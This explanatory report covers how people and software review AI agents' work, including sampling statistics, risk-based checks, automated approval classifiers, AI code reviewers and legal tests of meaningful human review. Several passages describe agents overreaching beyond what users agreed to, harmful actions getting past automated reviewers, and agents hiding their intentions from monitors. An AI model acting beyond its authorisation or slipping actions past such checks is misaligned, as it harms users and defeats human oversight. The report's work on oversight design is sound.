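Reviewers can't spot some flaws just by reading the plan. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a network connection that a company rule made impossible, and the rule was written down only in another team's documentation. Felder and colleagues therefore built a tool that makes the agent list its assumptions, give the evidence for each one, and state which sources it couldn't reach. Each stage of the plan ends with a test to run or a question that only a person may answer. These checkpoints address another complaint in the interviews, that an accepted plan doesn't bind the agent.

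Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan with the tool and one with an ordinary planning mode. With the tool, they spent longer on the review and felt more in control, and more of their requests were about what the software should do and how to verify it. The study measured what they asked for, not the share of flaws they caught.

The results of asking people directly about a plan's assumptions are too mixed to support a recommendation. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. People who first answered questions about the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly less often than people who answered none. After the researchers adjusted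 for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions.

For now, the main reason to review plans is that they are easy to change. Plan review may therefore be worthwhile even if it catches only a small share of errors, but it doesn't justify a lighter check of the result.

### What a random sample can find

Checkpoints help with one long job. If an agent finishes hundreds of jobs a day, a reviewer can instead pick some at random and examine them carefully. Let *p* be the share of jobs that are faulty, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *n* the number of jobs in the sample. Each job has a chance *cp* of being faulty and getting caught, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

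1 − (1 − *cp*)ⁿ

If 1% of jobs are faulty, a perfect reviewer who examines 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one fault. A reviewer who catches half of the faults has a 39% chance. For a 95% chance, the first reviewer needs to examine about 300 jobs and the second about 600.

A sample with no faults is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Under the statistical rule of three, if a perfect reviewer examines *n* jobs and finds nothing wrong, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 100 clean jobs, it could be as high as about 3%. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

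If a reviewer catches only a fraction *c* of faults, the upper limit on the fault rate after *n* apparently clean jobs is 3/(*cn*). After 100 such jobs, the fault rate could be as high as 6% if the reviewer catches half of the faults, or 20% if the reviewer catches 15% of them. A team needs to know its reviewers' catch rate to calculate this limit, and one way to measure it is to seed the work with known errors and count how many the reviewers find.

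The rule also assumes that the jobs are independent. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *READY or Not* against counting repeated runs of the same case as new cases, and say that an analysis should account for cases that come from the same patient or customer. The same applies to an agent's actions, because those in one long run may all depend on the same misunderstanding, or all be free of it. Checking a hundred actions from a hundred runs therefore shows more about how the agent usually behaves than checking a hundred actions from two long runs.

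Finding a fault in a spot check does little for the jobs outside the sample. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 jobs, ten of them faulty, and a reviewer who catches every fault examines 100. On average, the reviewer removes one faulty job, and nine remain among the 900 that nobody read. The sample mainly helps the team decide when to stop the agent, change its instructions or review everything.

Small daily samples can give early warning of a sharp drop in quality, even though they are nearly useless for confirming that faults are very rare. If an update raised the fault rate from 1% to 10%, a reviewer who catches half of the faults would have a 64% chance of finding at least one in 20 jobs, compared with about 10% at the old rate.

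Reviewers must also decide how long to spend on each job in the sample. As in the earlier time model, a few longer reviews can find more faults than many short ones if it takes several minutes just to understand each job.

Random sampling is worst at finding a single catastrophic action. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and one of them deletes the only copy of a database, a random 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including the deletion. If the reviewer would recognise it only half the time, the chance of finding it falls to one in twenty, and examining the sample more carefully can raise that to one in ten at most. If the agent has already carried out the action, finding it helps only with the investigation.

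### Choosing the riskiest work instead

A reviewer who can tell which jobs are more likely to be faulty should do better by checking those than by checking a random sample. Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI measured this advantage in a medical setting. Their method, READY, searches for the least human review an agent needs to reach a required level of reliability.

The study used 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each of 16 AI systems searched the record, gave an answer and stated its confidence as a percentage. Answers below a certain confidence went to a clinician. The researchers set each system's cut-off on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. To pass, a system and its reviewers had to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that together they got at least 76% of answers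 right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to pass, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its answers to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

We can estimate the share of answers that would have needed review if they had been selected at random. The researchers chose cut-offs that gave 81% correct answers on the first half of the questions, to leave a margin for error, and assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. If a random share *e* of answers goes to review, Sonnet 5's overall accuracy is (1 − *e*) × 72.5% + *e* × 90%. Reaching 81% takes an *e* of about 49%, and the same calculation gives 48% for GPT-5.4. Compared with random selection, selecting by confidence therefore reduced the review work by about two-fifths for Sonnet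 5 and about a fifth for GPT-5.4.

These are useful savings from a fairly weak signal. In the more confident half of their answers, Sonnet 5 was still wrong 16% of the time and GPT-5.4 21%. Reviewing the less confident half would have covered about 70% of Sonnet 5's errors and 62% of GPT-5.4's, compared with 50% for a random half. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels, and the method could make it pass only by sending every answer to a person.

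The result also assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time, but no clinicians reviewed the answers. Chatrath and colleagues calculate how far this accuracy could fall before each system failed. GPT-5.4 needed reviewers who were right at least 80.5% of the time, while Sonnet 5 needed only 67.7%. Real reviewers could do worse than 90% because the selected cases may be hard for people too. Seeing the agent's wrong answer first might also pull them towards the same mistake, as it did in the experiments on anchoring.

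Choosing which work to check by the agent's confidence works badly for silent defects, because an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may be confident in everything that follows from the misunderstanding. Other signs of risk, such as whether a change affects payments or how many customers it reaches, don't depend on how confident the agent is. A team can also check a small random sample of the jobs it has classed as safe. If reviewers keep finding faults there, the sorting is wrong, and the team would not have found out without the sample.

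### Matching the checks to the damage

When errors can spread into later work, the reviewer should use checkpoints to review the plan's assumptions, then the first results that later work will depend on, and then the finished job against the original request. In a data analysis, the reviewer might check which records the agent kept before it builds twenty charts from them. More checks make sense where the agent is unreliable or where redoing the work would take a lot of time or money. The final review still has to include the early steps, because the earlier reviewer may have missed something.

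Random spot checks suit frequent small faults that someone can repair later, such as expense claims in the wrong category, because stopping the agent for review before every claim would cost far more than the errors do. If 5% of claims are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors has a 78% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60. The team can then estimate the error rate and decide whether a better prompt, an automated test or more review is worth the cost.

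Every action that could cause rare but irreversible harm needs a check before the agent takes it. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, 20 of them delete data or send money, and one of those 20 would be a disaster. A reviewer has an hour, enough to spend three minutes on each of 20 actions, and would recognise the dangerous one 90% of the time if they checked it. Checking the 20 deletions and payments gives the reviewer a 90% chance of stopping the disaster, compared with 1.8% for checking 20 of the day's actions at random.

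This selection also helps reviewers stay attentive. One in 20 of the actions they review is dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But if they reviewed 20 payments a day and only one a year was disastrous, targets would be rare again.

The approach also relies on a complete list of dangerous actions. Some requests, such as running a setup script, don't show what they will do, so the software should hold back anything it can't classify. Where possible, a team should also make the harm reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for a month, so that a mistaken deletion found in a later spot check can still be undone.

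## Whether software should take over routine approvals

A person can spend a few minutes on each of 20 risky actions a day, but not on each of several hundred permission prompts. In Anthropic's tester study, people approved most of the dangerous commands that an automated reviewer blocked. OpenAI and Anthropic now let software answer most of these prompts. Whether that is wise depends on how well the software performs in real work and whether it detects mistakes that the agent missed.

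### How an automated reviewer works

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, and a second agent judges its requests to go beyond it. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, the second agent sees the request, the user's messages and a shortened record of the work, but not Codex's private reasoning. Codex's instructions forbid it to work around a refusal. The software stops Codex if the second agent refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50.

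Anthropic draws the boundary differently, letting Claude Code read files and edit the project folder without review because the developer can undo those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to a classifier. Unlike OpenAI's reviewer, the classifier doesn't receive what the agent's tools return, because a file or web page might contain instructions meant to mislead it. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named a job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

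The classifier has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the second stage can only turn refusals into approvals, and it wrongly approved some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged.

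The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Better models may make this mistake less often, but sometimes only the user knows what they meant.

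### OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Auto-review in use at OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The user would have faced 720 prompts with manual approval but faced only three with Auto-review. That is 240 times fewer, which is consistent with OpenAI's general estimate of about 200 times. At eight seconds each, 720 prompts would take 96 minutes, enough time to spend 32 minutes on each of the three. Those three are also more likely than an average prompt to involve something dangerous, which should help the user stay alert.

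However, the user never sees the 713 requests that the software reviewer approved, so checking the other three carefully cannot correct a mistake among the 713. The share of dangerous requests caught therefore depends mainly on the software. OpenAI tested it on synthetic cases in which an agent overreached by sending data to the wrong place, weakening security or doing something irreversible, and it refused 90.3% of them. Suppose all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct. If the software also catches 90.3% of dangerous requests in real work, it let through about 0.75 dangerous requests in the snapshot, or three in every 40,000 actions. If it catches only half, it let through seven.

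The reviewer seems to refuse few sound requests. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may be correct refusals of requests that someone had approved without reading.

Most of the reduction in prompts comes from the sandbox, since 92.8% of the actions had no human or AI review. If too many harmless requests still reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends allowing specific folders or commands in the sandbox rather than granting broad permissions.

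### Harm in real sessions

Synthetic cases can't show how much harm occurs in ordinary use. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, meaning damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

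Users chose the mode themselves, because automatic review did not become the default until August. People who chose manual approval may have been doing more dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes how Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, normally uses automatic review but switches it off for live infrastructure and checks every action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if the people supervising them are more careful.

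The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety software flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. At the reported rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would have involved serious harm. These counts are invented, but the flagging rates could well differ between modes. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in automatic mode, so each session may contain more for the software to flag.

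It is also unclear how much manual approval took place in the manual sessions, because almost half of users let some shell commands run without asking. Some of the harmful actions may never have produced a prompt. Anthropic's result is encouraging, but would be much more convincing if the company assigned the mode at random and graded a random sample of all sessions, including unflagged ones.

### Giving an AI code reviewer more time

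Whether a longer review catches more faults in finished code is a question for AI reviewers as well as people. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason and test before answering. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Anthropic models review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a widely used web framework. All the patches passed the project's original tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter tests and a later check of the labels, so their defects were silent. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

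| Model and effort | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 33% | 6% | 22 seconds |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 53% | 6% | 39 seconds |
| Opus 5.5, high | 55% | 6% | 49 seconds |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 35% | 6% | 17 seconds |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 40% | 9% | 19 seconds |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 51% | 9% | 30 seconds |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 22% | 6% | 19 seconds |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 36% | 20% | 28 seconds |
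| Haiku 5.5, high | 49% | 11% | 59 seconds |

More effort helped all three models, although the gain for Sonnet narrowly missed statistical significance. Opus, the largest model, caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium. This looks like the earlier curve for human review time, with a ceiling a little above half. At low effort, Opus approved 18 of the 90 patches without any reasoning, and six of those were wrong. Whenever any of the models reviewed a patch without reasoning, it approved the patch.

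About a sixth of Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong. If incoming patches were wrong at that rate, review by Opus at medium effort would lower the share of wrong patches among those approved from 16.7% to 9.1%. That reduction is worth having for under ten cents a review, but a team could not safely stop all other checks. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers this way, which makes their conclusion that no setting is "a strong gate" more believable.

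The misses may be less serious than they look. An AI model compared the failing tests with the original bug reports. It judged that the reports clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. Opus at medium effort caught five of the six. When Shen and colleagues left out the 32 doubtful patches, they could no longer show clearly that high effort beat low effort.

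Across all the settings, the reviewers approved a wrong patch in 290 cases. In 111 of those, they described the defect but decided that it didn't matter. The verdict alone doesn't show this, and a person who spends a minute reading the comments might disagree with the approval.

### When the author and the reviewer share blind spots

Two reviewers catch more faults than one reviewer only if they miss different things. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this to AI reviewers from the same model family as the model that wrote the work. If two reviewers each miss 45% of faults independently, about 20% of faults will get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 45% will get past both, and the second review catches nothing new.

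Many companies run this risk. Kerner reports that in the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey and sells AI review, had an interest in this result too. In the same survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This removes mistaken objections, but it can't catch a fault the AI reviewer didn't flag.

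A team should start the review in a new session, as the Claude Code team does, because this easily fixes part of the problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated identical code changes and actions more leniently when the work was presented as their own earlier in the same conversation. A correct patch got a higher rating than an incorrect one about 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when the model rated its patch in the same response where it wrote it. More reasoning didn't consistently help.

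A new session doesn't change what the model knows. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Based on their individual results, Claude and GPT-5.4 would have found about 64% together if their mistakes were independent, so even models from different companies seem to share some blind spots. Claude's results also varied a lot between runs, and software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors without a person checking.

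Having a different model review the work can also make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model solved 116 programming problems and another corrected the solutions without running them. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%. Review by GPT-5.5 lowered the share of Claude's that worked from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it fixed three solutions and broke 13. The reviewer submitted the final version itself, so a mistaken objection could directly break a working solution. A reviewer that can only comment or refuse would do less harm, which is a good reason to limit it to those actions.

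### Objections to automated approval

Neither company offers a guarantee, and in both companies' security tests attackers got some harmful actions past the automated reviewer. A person clicking through prompts offers no guarantee either, but people's lapses are scattered. Everyone who uses the same automated reviewer shares its weaknesses, so one kind of misjudgment could cause damage in thousands of projects. However, the company can correct such a weakness for all users at once, while no one can do the same for lapses caused by developers' fatigue.

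Another objection is that most of the evidence comes from companies selling the tools. OpenAI wrote its own synthetic cases, and Anthropic ran its own comparison. Some newer outside evidence is less favorable. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines commands whose text doesn't show what they will do. In its example, the same routine command to rebuild a program deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because the build scripts differ.

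Caper runs an AI agent's command in a sealed environment, gives an AI reviewer a short report of the command's effects, and undoes everything if the reviewer refuses. Its developers compared it with six existing systems, including Claude Code's automatic mode, on 102 tasks where the harm lay in code that the command ran. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks with harmless code. On 682 tasks designed by another team, the gap was smaller, with harm in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and at least 14.8% with the others.

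Wu, Chen and colleagues built both Caper and the set of tasks on which it did best, and they ran Claude Code's classifier on an OpenAI model, so these results aren't fair estimates of how Anthropic's product performs. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the sealed environment, so it blocks network access. Still, better evidence made a larger difference here than extra effort did for the code reviewers, and it would probably help human reviewers too.

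OpenAI itself raises the hardest objection to answer, which is that Auto-review doesn't protect against an agent that hides its intentions. Anthropic replies that its classifier ignores the agent's reasoning and can block a harmful action whatever the motive. That helps only if the action reaches the classifier and looks harmful. But a harmless-looking request can also fool a person answering prompts, and that person wouldn't see the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox either. Hidden intentions are therefore a weak argument for keeping manual prompts, but a good one for other kinds of monitoring, such as having software read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI also recommends.

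### What the companies still leave to people

Codex still asks the user before it operates another application on the computer. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse again. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. The user's instruction then serves as the approval, so users need to be more careful about what they ask for.

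Anthropic's classifier never approves sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do that must leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. Manual approval prompts also return after the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The companies sort code changes by risk. Wang et al. report that on the Claude Code team, a classifier decides whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people, and changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to need approval from at most one person, who can be the author of the change. Human approval may then mean only that the developer who ran the agent was satisfied.

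Meta's system also sorts changes by risk. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), developers reverted the automatically approved changes a third as often as others, which is expected if the system picks the safest changes. Meta then raised the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile and found no loss of safety, a more informative result. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source AI project, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes written by its own maintainers.

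Some of Anthropic's customers check more of Claude's actions themselves than the product requires. Vorwerck describes a manager at the health company Garner who doesn't let the classifier approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro uses automatic mode for all coding but reads every review Claude writes of a colleague's work before sending it. Sending these messages wouldn't damage a computer, but they can't be taken back once someone has read them.

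## How to tell whether a review really took place

Most approvals that companies still leave to people are for work whose mistakes are hard to undo. If something goes wrong, the company may have to show that the person really checked. European courts and regulators have dealt with this problem for years in decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or suspending a driver. They mainly examine what the reviewer knew and had the power to change. An organisation has to test reviewers to find out how often they would stop faulty work.

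### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can't avoid this rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every result. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data protection authorities, still count a decision as solely automated if the employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

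Reviewers may also need information that the software lacks. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) gives the example of hiring software that counts years of experience while a person assesses skills that an application form can't capture. The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes a civil servant who would once have visited a family at home to assess its finances but now has only an online form, and spending more time on the form won't replace the visit.

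The UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*, UK organisations may make significant decisions that are solely automated if they provide safeguards, except where sensitive data such as health records are involved. Organisations in the EU need the person's explicit consent, a law that allows such a decision, or a contract that makes it necessary. A sham review may therefore make a decision unlawful in the EU, while in the UK it usually means the organisation owed the person safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision.

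The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists five conditions for meaningful human review in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. These conditions apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Random sampling can still measure how often a hiring agent makes mistakes, but it doesn't turn the rejections nobody reviewed into human decisions. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person was involved.

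*Meaningful human involvement* reports the ICO's finding that most employers thought their recruitment software only supported their managers' decisions. One employer's tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

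An average review time could easily hide this. If the manager spent ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 80 others, the average would be about two minutes.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Explaining the bias to people helped only somewhat in Skitka's experiment. Hsu and colleagues object that the Act requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated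 products.

None of these laws or guidelines sets a minimum review time. The Dutch regulator comes closest by noting that time constraints can affect the outcome, as Privacy-Web reports in *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*. The same minimum for a speeding fine and a mortgage would make little sense. But a reviewer who must consider the relevant data needs at least enough time to read it, so the rules imply a minimum for each kind of decision.

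These rules cover an agent that screens job applicants, but usually not one that writes code. The British rules may change. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in mid-November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO had also asked for evidence about AI agents, including on logging, for a future statutory code.

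### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whom Uber had locked out of its app over alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and the company said a specialist team then investigated. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that the employees had the knowledge and qualifications to assess the cases properly.

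In 2021, the lower court also ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose software deducted money from drivers' earnings for invalid trips. That case involved no human review. The Uber ruling is more useful for judging approvals because it suggests that a company has to prove that a review had substance, and that naming the team responsible may not be enough.

Uber is now in a separate dispute over whether people were involved in deactivating drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch regulator found that Uber had deactivated accounts fully automatically in incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. But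 a policy only establishes what should have happened, so a record made at the time, showing what evidence the reviewer opened and the reason for the decision, would be much stronger proof that someone reviewed a particular driver's case.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Review time became the evidence in a dispute about the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, the software recommended denial and a doctor approved it. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they could deny 50 claims in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

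At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If a doctor needs at least one minute to open a file and judge whether a treatment was necessary, the doctors could have reviewed at most 6,000 claims in that time, or 2%. The average doesn't show which claims were reviewed, but it rules out a review of most of them.

Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that the system used simple matching, not AI, to speed up payment for common and relatively inexpensive procedures, and that patients had already received the care. This is a reasonable defence of the software, because a doctor may have little to add to a simple comparison of codes, but it does much less to justify presenting the result as a doctor's judgment.

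Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their insurance plans entitled them to a decision by a doctor. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to go ahead, but did not decide whether Cigna's reviews were adequate.

### What approval logs can rule out

The same calculation works for an agent's approval log. If an adequate review takes at least *m* seconds and the average logged time is *t* seconds, at most *t*/*m* of the items can have been adequately reviewed. For example, if prompts stay open for an average of five seconds and a person needs at least 20 seconds to understand the command and its target, no more than a quarter of the approvals can have received that much attention. The true share is probably lower, because the logged time includes time when the prompt sat unread.

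This calculation fails if the reviewer read the work somewhere else. A developer may study a code change in an editor for half an hour, then open the approval page and click within two seconds. A familiar command may also need only a glance. The minimum review time should therefore come from watching people review properly, and the log should include the other places where they read the work.

A long approval time is weak evidence that a review took place. The reviewer may have gone to lunch or stared at the screen while thinking about something else. If managers reward long review times, people can also wait before clicking. Comparing times across items is more informative. Someone who spends about 30 seconds on every change, whether it has ten lines or a thousand, probably isn't reading the large ones.

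The rejection rate is also more useful for showing that a review was inadequate than for showing that it was sound. Let *r* be the share of items the reviewer rejects and *p* the share that are faulty. Even if every rejection is correct, the share of faults caught can't exceed *r*/*p*. If a careful audit of a random sample suggests that 10% of an agent's work is faulty and the reviewer rejects 3%, the reviewer catches at most 30% of the faults. A rejection rate of 15% would set no such limit, but the reviewer could still have rejected the wrong items.

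As a starting point, the Dutch regulator suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an algorithm's result, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. The rejection rate shouldn't become a target, because a reviewer can meet a quota by rejecting items at random.

The edit rate is the share of items that a reviewer changes before approving them. An edit is some evidence that the reviewer looked at the content, but they may fix a spelling mistake in an email and miss that it's going to the wrong customer. People also edit things that were fine, as they did with the alarm-setting plan in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment. Some reviewers rarely edit because they send work back to the agent with instructions, which may be logged as a rejection or not logged at all.

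| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Some approvals were too fast for anyone to have read the material | The reviewer was away, or read the work elsewhere |
| Rejection rate | An upper limit on the catch rate, if the fault rate is known | Better work lowers it, and random refusals raise it |
| Edit rate | The reviewer looked at some of the content | Edits may be cosmetic or harmful |

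Hsu and colleagues want banks to collect all three measures, record whether the reviewer could see the affected resource and the likely consequences, and have someone assess the quality of a sample of reviews. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established which values separate a real review from a reflexive one, and that the right minimum may differ between fields. Until someone does, a bank can use these measures to find reviewers or teams worth examining, but not to certify that their approvals are meaningful.

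### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded error is a mistake that the organisation plants in work sent for review. The reviewer should refuse that work, so the organisation knows whether they decided correctly, which it usually doesn't know for real work.

Airport security does this routinely with a method called threat image projection. While a screener examines passengers' luggage, software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The screener either flags the bag or lets it through. The software then reveals that the threat was artificial and records a hit or a miss. Screeners know that artificial threats are added, but not when the next one will appear.

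The advantage over a separate exam is that screeners are doing their normal job, with the usual distractions and a long run of harmless bags. An exam could make reviewers look much better than they are, as the test with many cancers did for the mammogram readers described earlier.

Planting threats may also reduce misses. Bursts of frequent targets did so in Wolfe and colleagues' laboratory experiments, although threats planted at airports usually appear one at a time. Screeners who score better on projected images don't necessarily find more real weapons, because they may just have learned to recognise the artificial ones.

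Hsu and colleagues propose the same kind of test for people who approve an agent's actions. The software would occasionally show the reviewer a materially wrong proposal, such as a payment to the wrong account, and block the action if the reviewer approved it. Anthropic's tester study used a similar method, but with only one dangerous command per tester. An organisation needs many more to learn much about an individual reviewer.

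### What 12 catches out of 20 mean

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors. The measured catch rate is 60%, but luck plays a large part in a sample this small. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. With *q* for the measured rate, *n* for the number of seeded errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

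[*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *q* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the reviewer may miss most errors or catch more than three-quarters of them. If the reviewer caught 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%.

The organisation also needs to measure the same reviewer's false rejection rate on sound items.

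Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real ones the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer also found nine real faults in the same batch of work. If real faults are about as easy to find as seeded ones, those nine are about 60% of the total, so there were about 15 real faults and about six remain. With the ends of the interval in place of 60%, the estimate ranges from three to 14 remaining.

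Collecting enough data takes a while. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one contains a seeded error, it takes four working weeks for them to see 20 seeded errors. A team of ten could reach 20 in two days, but the team's average could hide a few people who catch nothing.

### Finding the review time that the work needs

An organisation can repeat the test with different amounts of review time. It would take finished jobs of similar size, plant errors in some and leave the others sound, and randomly assign each job a time allowance. Random assignment avoids the weakness of the code review studies, in which reviewers chose their own pace. Every reviewer would work under every allowance, and nobody would see the same job twice.

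The table gives invented results for 80 seeded jobs at each allowance. The last column shows how many extra hours of review the company needs for each additional fault it catches, compared with the row above. This calculation assumes that the company reviews 1,000 real jobs, 100 of them faulty, and that reviewers catch real faults as often as seeded ones.

| Time per job | Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Extra hours per extra fault caught |
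|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24 of 80 | 30% | 21–41% | – |
| 10 minutes | 40 of 80 | 50% | 39–61% | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 54 of 80 | 68% | 57–77% | 10 |
| 40 minutes | 57 of 80 | 71% | 61–80% | 89 |

Increasing review time from 10 to 20 minutes per job adds about 167 hours for the 1,000 jobs and catches 17.5 more faults, or about one for every ten hours. This is worthwhile if a missed fault creates more than ten hours of work for the company. Going from 20 to 40 minutes adds another 333 hours and catches only about four more faults, a gain that could easily be due to chance. For most companies, 20 minutes would be the sensible choice.

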